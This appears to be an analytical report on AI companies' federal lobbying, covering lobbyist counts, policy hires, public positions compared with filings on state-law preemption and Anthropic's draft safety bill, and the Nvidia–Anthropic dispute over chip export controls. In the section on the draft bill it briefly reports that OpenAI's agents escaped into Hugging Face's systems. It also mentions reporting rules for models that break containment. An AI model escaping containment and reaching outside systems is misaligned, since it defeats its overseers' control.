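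In the second quarter, the six companies' total number of lobbyists rose by 17 to 324. Alphabet's count rose by 23, from 88 to 111, so the combined count for the other five probably fell slightly. Alphabet's reported spending also rose.

Spending and headcount don't always move together. Meta had 86 lobbyists in both quarters, while its spending fell by more than $1 million.

A headcount is also a poor measure of effort. Because the 20 percent test applies to each client separately, someone at an outside firm can qualify as a lobbyist after a few days' work in a quarter. Issue One's count therefore makes a company that hires many firms for small jobs appear to lobby more than one that relies on its own staff. The count also covers lobbying on all subjects, including tax and social media.

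Some coverage has described the figure as a count of AI lobbyists. *Big AI is Blitzing Washington*, an opinion article in Common Dreams, refers to 234 lobbyists "for AI policy specifically", or about one for every 1.5 members of Congress. But 234 lobbyists for 535 members would be one for every 2.3. Issue One used the 1.5 ratio for its count of 324, although the ratio for that count is closer to 1.7. The opinion article may have transposed two digits, or combined one count with the ratio from another.

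### Lobbyists who work for more than one AI company

Issue One counted 31 people who lobbied for two or more of the six companies in the second quarter of 2026. The press release for its analysis gives 30, possibly because that was the first-quarter number. Either figure is about a tenth of the six companies' lobbyists. The share among outside lobbyists must be higher, because in-house lobbyists work for only one company.

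Sharing a lobbyist can suit clients that want the same thing. Two companies that both want faster permits for data centres lose nothing by having the same person ask for them, and each may pay less than it would for separate representation. Many other clients that share a lobbyist have unrelated interests. Samp lobbied for both OpenAI and the robot maker Boston Dynamics, according to PYMNTS, and few bills would set those two companies against each other.

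An outside firm has a conflict when its clients disagree. Nvidia and Anthropic want different things on chip exports, and a lobbyist who worked for both could not press both cases in the same Senate office with much credibility. The firm could assign the clients to different lobbyists, agree not to lobby on the subject for either, or quietly put more effort into the client that pays more. The last possibility matters most for newer companies, because an incumbent may have been the firm's client for years and have much more business to offer it.

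A shared lobbyist also learns both clients' plans, including which parts of a bill each would give up in a negotiation, and even a careful lobbyist can't forget one client's fallback position while advising the other.

It isn't clear how often these conflicts of interest occur. Issue One counted 31 people who could face one but did not publish their names, and the Lobbying Disclosure Act has no rules on such conflicts. Matching names across quarterly reports would show which lobbyists worked for two AI companies on the same bill, but not whether the companies were on opposite sides, because the reports don't include positions. The count is not evidence that any of the 31 had a conflict.

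It also leaves out possible conflicts with clients outside the six companies. Ballard Partners, which lobbies for Anthropic, has also signed SK Americas, a unit of the South Korean group SK, to work on US semiconductor policy, according to O'Dwyer's *Anthropic Plays Ballard Card* (2026). SK makes memory chips, and Anthropic reports lobbying on chip export controls. Ballard's work for Anthropic focuses on defence procurement, so the two assignments may never overlap.

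### Policy staff and advisers who are not registered

Mint's *OpenAI brings in political heavyweights as US states race to regulate AI*, which relays reporting by Axios, calls Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, the company's "chief lobbyist". Neither Lehane nor Ann O'Leary, the vice president of global policy and a former chief of staff to California's governor, Gavin Newsom, is among the four lobbyists in OpenAI's report for the end of 2025. Both may fall below the 20 percent threshold, so their absence doesn't mean that OpenAI broke the law.

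Much of Lehane's strategy concerns the states, where the federal act doesn't apply. In September 2026, OpenAI appointed Jessica Schumer, who had run Amazon's public policy work in New York, to handle policy in the Northeast. She is the daughter of Chuck Schumer, the Senate minority leader. Caulder Harvill-Childs, a Republican who came from Meta, covers the Southeast. A third appointee, Thomas MacLellan, works on state cyber defence. None of the three would have to appear in a federal report unless they also lobbied federal officials.

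Anthropic founders Dario Amodei and Jack Clark were due to meet policymakers on Capitol Hill in September 2025, after a company event about the government's use of AI, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic makes its pitch to DC*. The company's policy staff and advisers that year included Elizabeth Kelly, Tarun Chhabra and Ben Buchanan, who had all worked on policy for the Biden administration. LegiList's page lists eight in-house lobbyists for Anthropic, and none of these five people is among them.

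Anthropic has also hired Harrison Fields, a former Trump press aide, who advises the company but says he does not lobby for it, according to The Daily Beast. This is possible under the Lobbying Disclosure Act because an adviser can suggest whom to approach and how to phrase a request while someone else makes the contact.

### New offices in Washington

In March 2026, Anthropic announced its first Washington office and plans to triple its public policy team, according to The Daily Perspective's *Anthropic expands DC footprint amid Pentagon standoff* (2026). The company also launched the Anthropic Institute, which brings together its research on AI's economic and social effects.

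Anthropic listed the same seven registered lobbyists in its reports for the quarters that ended in March and June, so the list did not grow after the announcement. Anthropic may not have filled the new jobs by then, or it may have filled them with researchers, writers and policy analysts who don't lobby enough to qualify as lobbyists. In the second case, the number of registered lobbyists will continue to understate the size of the team.

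OpenAI opened an office near the White House in May 2026. Common Dreams, which opposes the industry's influence, says the office is called the Workshop and is OpenAI's first lobbying office in the city. AI Directory, citing The New York Times, reported that both companies were opening offices in Washington and hiring lobbyists.

OpenAI and Anthropic had each been lobbying for more than two years by then, so neither needed a large office to start lobbying. A permanent office makes it easier to hold events and show officials a product. A company's reported lobbying expenses should include only the part of the rent that supports lobbying, so an expensive building used mainly for demonstrations and research might barely affect the total.

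### Hiring for the Trump administration

OpenAI's contract with Miller Strategies took effect on 11 November 2024, six days after Donald Trump won the presidential election. One of the firm's two lobbyists on the account, Jonathan Hiler, had been director of legislative affairs for Mike Pence, the vice president in Trump's first term.

Miller Strategies earned $680,000 from OpenAI by the end of 2025, or about $136,000 for each quarter it worked for the company. Akin Gump and DLA Piper, which had both started a year earlier, averaged about $71,000 and $66,000 a quarter. The difference suggests that OpenAI placed a high value on Miller Strategies. OpenAI may have begun talks with the firm before the vote, but the hiring date and the fees both suggest that it hired the firm because of the new administration.

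Anthropic took longer to adjust. Albergotti reported that White House officials complained at a meeting in May 2025 that Anthropic had hired former Biden staff. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, later accused the company of retaining liberal staff to "lobby for the old Biden AI agenda," according to the Washington Examiner.

The filings don't support that description of Anthropic's registered lobbyists. Before the 2026 additions, Anthropic had four in-house lobbyists. Three had worked for Republicans: Croghan in Trump's first administration, Graham in George W. Bush's, and Powell in the House. Only Peters had worked for a Democrat. Most of what Anthropic paid outside firms up to the end of 2025 also went to firms that Republicans had founded. But the officials' complaint was about policy staff such as Kelly and Chhabra, whose contacts with the government might never appear in a filing.

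Two of the three people Anthropic added in early 2026 had Democratic backgrounds. Maturo had worked for several House Democrats. According to Anthropic's filing, Merkel worked for Senator Patty Murray, a Democrat, for 12 years and then in the Biden White House for a year, although Albergotti described Merkel as one of the policy staff who had worked for Republicans.

Anthropic hired outside firms for contacts in the Trump administration. Fierce's team includes Patrick Clifton, a special assistant to Trump from 2017 to 2019. Brian Ballard leads Ballard Partners' work for Anthropic, and his team includes Micah Ketchel, who was a special adviser to the National Security Council during Trump's second term, according to O'Dwyer's.

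O'Dwyer's reported the Ballard hire on 14 April 2026, after Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had declared Anthropic a supply chain risk and barred the Pentagon from using its technology. Ballard was hired to work on defence procurement, the subject of that dispute. This hire is much more strongly linked to the dispute than Anthropic's in-house additions are.

Anthropic may have needed Ballard to lobby the Defense Department. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's seven in-house lobbyists worked on military procurement and reported contacting Congress, the White House, the Commerce Department and the Treasury, but not the Defense Department. If Ballard lobbied the Defense Department for Anthropic that quarter, the contact should appear in Ballard's report.

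## Positions on AI safety rules and state laws, compared with the filings

Lobbying reports show which subjects a company raised with Congress but not what it asked for. Public statements can fill part of that gap, though a company may take one position in public and another in a senator's office. Checking for this takes three steps:

1. Find the company's public position and its date.
2. Find the bill or subject in the lobbying reports for the same period.
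3. Look for independent evidence of the side the company took, such as a letter to lawmakers, testimony, a leaked draft or a lawmaker's account.

A case is consistent if the independent evidence matches the public position and inconsistent if it conflicts. Without such evidence, the case is undeterminable even when the subjects match, because supporters and opponents of a bill describe it in the same words in their filings. The dates matter because a company that publicly changes its position and then lobbies for the new one is consistent.

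### The attempt to freeze state AI laws

Congress has not passed an AI safety law, so states have written their own. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, requires large AI developers to publish safety frameworks and report safety incidents. New York's RAISE Act followed that December with similar rules, and Illinois's SB 315 added independent audits in 2026. Technology companies object that different rules in each state are costly to follow, and many want Congress to preempt them.

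The first attempt to block state AI laws was the ten-year freeze in the House version of the 2025 budget bill. It covered much more than the safety of advanced models. Massoglia (2025) writes in *Money in Politics Roundup* that it would have blocked state bills to prevent discrimination by AI, protect minors from manipulation, and require transparency for consumers.

The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the freeze, with only Thom Tillis of North Carolina voting to keep it. That margin exaggerates the opposition to preemption, because Ted Cruz of Texas, who led the push for the freeze in the Senate, also voted to remove it after a compromise with Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee on a shorter version collapsed. The administration failed to get preemption into a second bill that year, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft*.

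In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department, the Commerce Department and two regulatory commissions to identify and challenge "onerous" state AI laws. The order also directed the Commerce Department to restrict some federal broadband money for states with such laws (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave state laws on children's online safety alone.

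Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, replied that "an executive order can't block states." The president can order agencies to sue states or withhold grants, but overriding a state law takes a court ruling or an act of Congress. Lawsuits are also slow, because each one challenges a single law and the plaintiff must show that the law is unconstitutional. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which wants Congress to act instead, notes that the Justice Department relied on a private company, xAI, to bring the suit in Colorado. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress to preempt state AI laws that "impose undue burdens."

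### Federal proposals in 2026

At the start of June 2026, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary arrangement in which developers give the government up to 30 days to examine a model's cybersecurity risks before public release. But the government could also restrict models through export controls, which it used on 12 June to halt access to two Anthropic models. It lifted the restrictions on 30 June.

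In the same week as the order, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a discussion draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have overridden state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, but not laws on how people use or deploy them. According to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), a document from Trahan's office described the California, New York and Illinois safety laws as "federalized" under the bill. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the draft the best federal framework yet proposed for frontier AI safety, but argued that its sweeping preemption would do more harm than the rest of the bill would do good.

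In July, Obernolte and Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act, which would let the government stop the deployment of dangerous models. In September, Stan (2026) reported in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* that a separate Senate draft would override state laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. Two weeks later, Everett and Gold (2026) reported in *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* that the Senate talks had stalled.

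Democrats then won both chambers in the November elections. According to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026), Trahan is now rewriting the FRONTIER Act to preempt only state laws weaker than the federal one, and Obernolte has not yet agreed to the changes. That version would help companies that want a minimum national standard much more than those that want a single set of rules.

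### OpenAI and licensing

OpenAI's best-known position on safety rules comes from chief executive Sam Altman's testimony to a Senate subcommittee. Altman (2023), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate*, asked the government to consider "licensing or registration requirements" for models above a certain level of capability. He also wanted developers to test their models before release and publish the results.

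OpenAI's first lobbying reports came a few months later. ProPublica lists four bills from the filings of OpenAI's outside firm: the CREATE AI Act, Klobuchar's elections bill, the Federal Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Act, and the Artificial Intelligence Research, Innovation, and Accountability Act. None would have required a licence to build or release a model. OpenAI's lobbyists may have argued for licensing in meetings about AI policy in general, or they may never have mentioned it.

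There is better evidence from California. In 2024, OpenAI paid a lobbying firm $107,750 for work on bills that included SB 1047, an earlier and stricter safety bill, according to the Revolving Door Project. OpenAI opposed the bill, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. This opposition doesn't contradict OpenAI's call for federal licensing, but it shows that the company was willing to fight a state safety bill while the federal law it had asked for did not exist.

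By 2025, OpenAI had changed its public position. In March, its head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, sent the White House proposals for a "purely voluntary" partnership between AI companies and the government. In return, Lehane (2025) wanted relief from the 781 state AI bills he counted, including preemption of rules on frontier model security like those in SB 1047. He acknowledged in a footnote that preemption would need an act of Congress.

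Two months later, Altman told senators that requiring government approval before a model's release would be "disastrous," as Tech Brew (2025) reported. This reversed his 2023 testimony. But he said it at a public hearing, so it isn't evidence that OpenAI lobbied against its stated position.

OpenAI's lobbying reports contain little information about the change. Its report for the last quarter of 2025, when Trump signed the order against state AI laws, mentions neither the order nor any bill. The Revolving Door Project's profile of Altman places the March proposals and the December order side by side. That doesn't show that OpenAI had a part in the order, because the two were nine months apart and other companies had also asked for preemption.

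### OpenAI and state laws in 2026

OpenAI's plan for federal AI legislation, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (June 2026), proposes what the company calls reverse federalism. States would pass similar safety laws, Congress would turn them into a national law, and that law would then preempt state laws on the same risks. States would keep control of subjects such as youth protection and electricity.

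The plan would require the most capable models to undergo a government evaluation before release. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a federal testing body, would assess each model and recommend safeguards, but could not block its release. If the center missed its deadline, the developer could release the model without penalty.

The plan is stricter than OpenAI's 2025 proposals in two ways. It makes evaluation mandatory instead of voluntary, and it rejects blanket protection from liability, whereas the 2025 proposals offered liability protections to companies that took part. But in both years, OpenAI wanted federal law to preempt state laws on frontier safety.

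OpenAI's lobbying reports became slightly more informative in 2026. In the third quarter, the company lobbied on cybersecurity assessments of frontier models, AI safety oversight and antitrust protection for sharing information, according to UA.News. The antitrust entry looks like the June plan's request for legal certainty so that AI companies could share threat intelligence and lessons from incidents.

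OpenAI executives wrote to Massachusetts lawmakers to object to the AI language in a pending bill and suggested a requirement like the one in Illinois, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Breaks With Peers on Massachusetts AI Safety Bill*, which relays reporting by The Information. This matches the company's public position in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action*, where Lehane (2026) urged states to pass laws that mirror one another and warned them against "mission creep."

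OpenAI publicly took credit for the close match between New York's RAISE Act and California's law, while the Revolving Door Project says the New York bill was watered down. Both can be true, since one way to make two state laws match is to weaken the stricter one.

OpenAI also publicly and privately supported the June order on access to models. Its plan calls the order "an important step forward," and the Revolving Door Project reports that OpenAI collaborated on it with the White House.

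Trade associations are harder to assess. Chamber of Progress and TechNet, the two groups OpenAI is involved with, both lobbied against a California bill to restrict children's access to AI chatbots. Governor Newsom vetoed the bill, and OpenAI later backed a ballot initiative on children's safety. The record does not show whether OpenAI asked either group to oppose the bill or would have preferred that they didn't.

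### Anthropic and state laws

Anthropic's public record is more favourable to state rules. In August 2024 it cautiously supported SB 1047, according to Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024), while OpenAI opposed the bill. In September 2025 Anthropic endorsed SB 53 but said it would prefer frontier safety to be addressed at the federal level (Anthropic, 2025). It also complained in 2025 that some key definitions in New York's bill were too broad or unclear.

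Anthropic also opposed the ten-year freeze. In June 2025, chief executive Dario Amodei argued in The New York Times that Congress should require AI companies to be transparent instead of stopping states from acting, according to CryptoSlate's *Anthropic CEO calls for AI transparency*. The headline of Albergotti's article from that May calls the company an adversary of the budget bill, which is some outside evidence that it took the same side in Washington.

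In 2026 Anthropic supported the Massachusetts bill that OpenAI objected to. Safety groups also supported it, and one of them wrote to the lawmakers negotiating the final text.

Anthropic's federal reports are much more detailed than OpenAI's. For the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic listed 12 bills by number, along with the annual defence bill and other measures. They include:

| Subject | Examples |
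|---|---|
| Military AI | Secure and Accountable Military AI Act, Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act |
| Jobs | Workforce Transparency Act, AI-Related Job Impacts Clarity Act |
| Children's safety | GUARD Act, KIDS Act |
| Chip exports | MATCH Act, AI OVERWATCH Act, Chip Security Act |

The list does not include the Great American AI Act, although its sponsors released a discussion draft that quarter and the draft covered Anthropic's main safety issues. A discussion draft has no bill number, so any lobbying on it could appear under general entries such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation, Regulations and Standards."

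The report also doesn't give Anthropic's position on any of the 12 bills, including the two on military AI, which were of obvious interest to the company because of its dispute with the Pentagon.

### Anthropic's draft federal bill

On 16 October 2026, Politico published a draft AI safety bill that Anthropic had given to congressional offices. Four months earlier, in its Advanced AI Framework, Anthropic (2026) had written that Congress should not preempt state law unless it passes a federal law that "meets or exceeds the strongest measures" in the framework.

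The table compares the framework with the draft. Its account of the draft comes from CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*, Business Today's *Anthropic quietly pitches draft bill to limit how Washington halts dangerous AI* and Anthropic's head of federal affairs.

| | Framework, June 2026 | Draft bill, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Grounds for acting against a model | Missing reports, inadequate evaluation, or a significant risk of catastrophic harm | A foreseeable, imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people |
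| Source of the risk | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, automated AI research | Biological weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control |
| Who can stop a model | Several options, including a government agency or a court | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks |
| What they can stop | Deployment | Deployment and the developer's internal use |
| Independent evaluators | Suggests licensing and safeguards against choosing a lenient evaluator | Evaluators register with the Commerce Department, and developers can pay them |
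| State laws | Preemption only with a strong federal law, and only for specific functions | Overrides rules on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting |

An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the bill "represents the proposals" in the framework, according to Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026). Safety advocates disagreed, and the blogger thezvi collected many of their reactions in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*.

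Alex Bores, the New York legislator who sponsored the RAISE Act, argued that the draft was weaker than the framework and in places weaker than existing state laws, so by Anthropic's own standard it should not preempt anything. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the draft appeared to stop states from suspending dangerous models while making it very hard for a federal court to do so. The court would have to weigh the harm to the developer, and the Commerce Department would have to explain why no alternative could prevent the catastrophe. Calvin thought the public would have less protection from catastrophic risks than under current law.

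Charlie Bullock, who criticized the House draft's preemption, was more positive about Anthropic's bill, calling it "pretty reasonable" and more than other leading AI companies had proposed. The bill had better rules than the FRONTIER Act on evaluators' access to information, but it was weaker on emergency shutdowns and gave the government almost no power to write further rules. Bullock suggested that a company might reasonably want to limit those powers if it didn't trust the executive branch to use them responsibly.

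Anthropic had recent reason for such distrust because the government had halted its models on 12 June. The company had published the framework by 11 June. The framework gave Congress a range of options for stopping a dangerous model, and the draft contains a narrow one. The halt may have changed the company's position, although the framework already included safeguards against misuse of government power.

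Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team, replied publicly. thezvi, in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, quotes the reply at length. Cimino made four main points:

- **Preemption:** The draft would leave child protection, whistleblower laws and states' common law on liability alone. Anthropic would revise the wording "to better match the intentions" of its framework, and make clearer that states keep a role in setting standards for evaluators.
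- **Blocking models:** The power to halt a model is substantial and needs protection against abuse, but the standard of proof shouldn't be so high that the government never uses it.
- **The threshold for harm:** The figures of $1 billion and 50 people come from California law, though it is probably time to reconsider them.
- **Recent incidents:** The draft already requires developers to report a model that breaks containment and gains access to outside systems. Anthropic was working on stricter reporting rules.

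The point about California law is only a partial answer. The framework follows SB 53 in defining catastrophic risk as "foreseeable and material," and mentions imminent risk only as a reason for faster, temporary action. The draft allows a model to be blocked only if the risk is imminent. A model that would probably help someone build a biological weapon within two years might therefore meet the framework's definition but not qualify for blocking under the draft.

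Some criticism of the draft was overstated. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic proposes federal AI safety law to Congress* reported that the draft contradicted Anthropic's statement that states should keep full authority "absent a strong federal law." That statement allows a strong federal law to preempt state laws, so the draft contradicts it only if the draft is not strong. Thezvi argued that nothing in the draft would have applied when OpenAI's agents escaped into Hugging Face's systems in July. The escape would not have met the threshold for blocking a model, but by Cimino's account OpenAI would have had to report it.

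The draft still conflicts with Anthropic's June position. It overrides state rules but omits or narrows several of the framework's measures, and Cimino acknowledged that the preemption wording needed to change. Anthropic could argue that the framework offered blocking powers as options, not requirements, and that companies negotiating a bill rarely ask for everything they want. But its condition for preemption referred to the "strongest measures," and the draft is not based on those.

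Cimino said that Anthropic had shared the draft with a small number of offices. Sharing it to influence legislation would almost certainly count as lobbying, but a general entry in a lobbying filing, such as "Artificial Intelligence Legislation", would cover it. Without the leak, the public could not have compared what Anthropic proposed to Congress with what it had published in June.

### Google, Microsoft and Meta

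Google asked for federal preemption of state AI laws in a March 2025 submission to the White House, objecting to a "chaotic patchwork" of state rules on frontier AI, according to TechTarget. The submission states Google's public position, but neither it nor the long list of bills in Google's lobbying report shows what the company's lobbyists told members of Congress about those bills.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, testified alongside Altman in May 2025. Lima-Strong (2025) reported in *Sam Altman Testifies At US Senate Hearing On AI Competitiveness* that Smith and the other executives urged senators to take a hands-off approach. That testimony is Microsoft's public position, so it can't also be used to check that position independently.

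The evidence of Meta's position on preemption is even weaker. Meta names AI as a subject of its lobbying, but that doesn't show where it stands on preemption. Its funding of groups active in state elections is some evidence that it cares about state AI rules, but those groups don't file lobbying reports on its behalf. Issue One's claim that Meta sought legal immunity in the Kids Online Safety Act is more specific, but it comes from an opponent and concerns a different kind of law.

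Policy analysts said in May 2026 that major technology firms were increasingly lobbying Congress for preemption, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026). This industry-wide claim is plausible, but it doesn't settle any of these cases because it doesn't identify which company asked for what.

### Verdicts

| Company | Public position | Verdict | Reason |
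|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Licensing of advanced models, 2023 | Undeterminable | None of the four bills ProPublica lists concerned licensing |
| OpenAI | Federal preemption, 2025 | Undeterminable | No independent evidence of its lobbying on the freeze or the December order |
| OpenAI | Voluntary government testing, June 2026 | Consistent | A watchdog group reports that it worked with the White House on the order |
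| OpenAI | State laws that match one another, 2026 | Consistent | Its letters asked Massachusetts to follow Illinois |
| Anthropic | Opposition to the freeze, 2025 | Consistent | A reporter identified it as an adversary of the bill, though the evidence is thin |
| Anthropic | Mandatory transparency for developers | Consistent | Its draft bill requires safety frameworks and public reports |
| Anthropic | Preemption only with a strong federal law, June 2026 | Inconsistent | Its draft overrides state rules but falls short of its own framework |
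| Google | Federal preemption, 2025 | Undeterminable | No independent evidence of what its lobbyists asked for |
| Microsoft | Light regulation, 2025 | Undeterminable | The only evidence is its own testimony |
| Meta | No clear position on preemption | Undeterminable | Nothing specific to compare |

Only Anthropic was rated inconsistent, but this is weak evidence that it is less candid than the others. Politico obtained Anthropic's draft, and nobody has published a comparable document from Google, Microsoft or Meta. Any drafts those companies have circulated could depart further from their public positions.

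Detailed lobbying reports similarly expose a company to more questions than vague ones do. A journalist can ask Anthropic which side it took on each of the 12 bills it listed for the second quarter of 2026, then check the answer with the bills' sponsors. OpenAI's report for the end of 2025 names no bills. The official guidance on naming bills lacks the force of law, so a company that wants to avoid such questions has a reason to write only "artificial intelligence."

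## Chip export controls: Nvidia and Anthropic on opposite sides

Nvidia and Anthropic name several of the same chip export measures in their lobbying reports but take opposite public positions on them. Nvidia wants fewer limits on where it can sell its chips, while Anthropic wants stricter limits, above all on sales to China.

Under the export controls, a company needs a licence from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), part of the Commerce Department, to sell chips above a certain level of performance to Chinese customers. BIS can approve the sale, refuse it or attach conditions. After the Biden administration tightened the limits in late 2023, Nvidia's main product for China was the weaker H20. The Trump administration restricted sales of the H20 in April 2025 and lifted the restriction that summer. In December 2025 it also allowed sales of the more powerful H200. The controls still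 block sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, which are a generation ahead of the H200.

Nvidia's revenue from China depends on what Washington allows and what Chinese customers then buy. Nvidia had expected the H20 restriction to cost it $8 billion in a single quarter, but after the government lifted the restriction, sales of the chip came to only about $50 million in a quarter, according to Asianet Newsable's *Nvidia May Have Just Scored Big In DC*. In the three months to October 2026, Nvidia made $2.4 billion from less advanced chips in the region, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. The company has nevertheless told investors to expect no revenue from China and has stopped selling H200 chips there.

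Between December 2025 and May 2026, the US government approved shipments of nearly 900,000 Nvidia and AMD chips to Chinese companies, according to Khaleej Times' *Nvidia lawyer says Chinese tech giants gave feedback to US* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said at a hearing on 3 December 2026 that Nvidia had sold nearly a million advanced chips to China (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*). If Warren was relying on the 900,000 figure, she counted approvals as sales and AMD's chips as Nvidia's.

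### What each measure would do

The two companies' reports list six measures, of which only the AI Diffusion Rule is a regulation. This January 2025 Biden administration rule limited chip sales to all but 18 countries. The Trump administration stopped enforcing it and moved to rescind it, according to Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026). Nvidia's report identifies the rule by its Federal Register number and Anthropic's by its docket number, so a search for either number finds only one company's report.

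The GAIN AI Act would have made Nvidia, AMD and other chipmakers offer powerful AI chips to American customers before selling them in China and other countries under a US arms embargo, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Scores Lobbying Win as Congress Rejects Chip Export Bill* (2025). It would have mattered most during a shortage, when selling chips in China leaves fewer for American companies to buy.

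The Chip Security Act, which targets smuggling, would direct the Commerce Department to require a way of checking where exported chips end up. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, quotes the version that the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026. It gives the department up to a year to impose the requirement and allows software, firmware, hardware or physical methods, including periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who has no legal background, objects that a smuggler can move the chips before a scheduled inspection and wants random inspections instead. An earlier version had shorter deadlines, and Rehman assumes that industry pressure lengthened them but gives no evidence.

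As introduced in the House, the AI OVERWATCH Act would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences. Congress could then have blocked a sale by joint resolution, subject to a presidential veto. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the bill by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026, according to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*. Eastland reported that by December the bill also included a block of at least 18 months on sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern. A company that listed the bill in the first quarter may therefore have lobbied on a milder version than the one now before Congress.

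A Chinese company that can't buy an advanced chip can still rent time on one in another country, such as Malaysia. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would let the Commerce Department require a licence for such rentals when that access could pose a serious risk to national security or foreign policy.

The MATCH Act covers chipmaking machines. US officials would first ask allied governments to restrict sales to China by companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan. If the talks failed, the United States would impose its own controls on those companies. The act wouldn't limit Nvidia's sales, and it might help Nvidia by making it harder for Huawei, its main Chinese rival, to get chips made.

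### Nvidia's case

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has long argued that American companies need to compete in China, according to The Korea Times' *US lawmakers push for tougher China export controls in defense bill* (2026). The Townhall article, by a former congressman, gives a fuller version of the argument. Customers who choose a chip tend to adopt the software and services that go with it and rarely switch later. Keeping American chips out of a market therefore leaves that market to Chinese suppliers, and American companies lose sales that would have paid for research.

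The former congressman compares the chip bills with a law he voted for in 1998, which put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts. He thinks the same thing is starting to happen with chips. Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

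Huawei's growth is weaker evidence against the controls than it looks, because most of it came while the Trump administration was approving large numbers of American chip sales to China. Earlier controls may have given Huawei its opening, but there was no recent tightening to explain the latest increase. Supporters of the controls also worry about who uses the chips. Khaleej Times relayed a Reuters report that a Chinese university with close ties to the military bought H200 chips in October 2026 despite being on a US blacklist.

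Nvidia's second argument is that hackers would find any kill switch or backdoor built into its chips. In August 2025 the company wrote that its chips "do not and should not have kill switches and backdoors," according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Opposes Potential 'Kill Switch' Feature in Exported Chips*. A kill switch would let someone disable a chip remotely. Nvidia pointed to the Clipper Chip, a 1990s US encryption device with built-in government access that outsiders learned to tamper with.

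The argument is a reasonable objection to kill switches, but the Chip Security Act requires a way to check a chip's location, not a way to disable it, and the location check need not be part of the hardware. Nvidia may also have wanted to reassure Chinese regulators and customers. A few days before its statement, China's internet regulator had begun investigating whether the H20 could track its users or shut itself down, and Chinese customers were unlikely to buy chips they thought the US government could switch off.

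Some technology policy experts object to location tracking itself, telling Export Compliance Daily that it would worry customers about privacy and could lead to more intrusive controls built into chips. An industry group that includes Nvidia called the required mechanisms "new, untested, and potentially infeasible." That objection became harder to sustain on 30 November 2026, when Nvidia announced that it would require some overseas customers to install its Fleet Intelligence software, which can track a processor's location for government audits. The requirement applies to neoclouds, companies that specialise in renting out AI chips. The requirement shows that one form of tracking is feasible, but not that it would stop a determined smuggler.

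Nvidia has also softened its position on whether smuggling happens. Warren accused Huang of having said there was no evidence of it. At the December hearing, Huang said "I do believe that computers are being smuggled with our chips in it" (Mollman and Feldman, 2026, *Jensen Huang hearing*), but he maintained that Nvidia itself had complied with the controls.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic bases its case for export controls on national security. Tarun Chhabra, one of its policy staff, testified to the Senate Foreign Relations Committee on 2 December 2025. Chhabra (2025) argued that the country that leads in AI will shape the global order, so it matters whether democracies or authoritarian states build the most powerful systems. Training such systems requires advanced chips, and on this view selling them to China gives up an advantage the United States would struggle to recover.

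The company's specific proposals go back to March 2025. Export Compliance Daily's *AI Firm Calls on Trump to Tighten Chip Controls* (2025) reported that Anthropic wanted the administration to do the following:

- Restrict the H20, which the controls then didn't cover.
- Require an agreement between governments, with measures against smuggling, before a country could host certain data centres with more than 50,000 American chips.
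- Make countries with a high risk of smuggling align their export rules with those of the United States and ban their companies from working with the Chinese military.

The government restricted the H20 about a month later, as Anthropic had asked, but the timing alone doesn't show that the request had any effect.

Nvidia's market argument is a direct reply to the second and third proposals. A government that has to negotiate a treaty and rewrite its export laws to get American chips might buy Huawei's instead. The severity of this risk depends on how good Huawei's chips are and how many it can supply outside China, which its shipments inside China don't show.

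Anthropic also has a commercial interest. It needs enormous amounts of computing power, and chips that Nvidia can't sell in China may end up in American data centres that Anthropic can use. The GAIN AI Act would have given American buyers legal priority for those chips. The Chip Security Act offers Anthropic much less, since tracking exported chips doesn't increase the supply in the United States. But all of the measures could slow Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its lobbying on them fits both motives. Nvidia's financial interest in the opposite outcome is at least as direct.

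Anthropic has kept lobbying on chip exports since June 2026, when the government applied export controls to the company's own models without an interagency review, according to S&P Global (2026).

### Which measures each company reported

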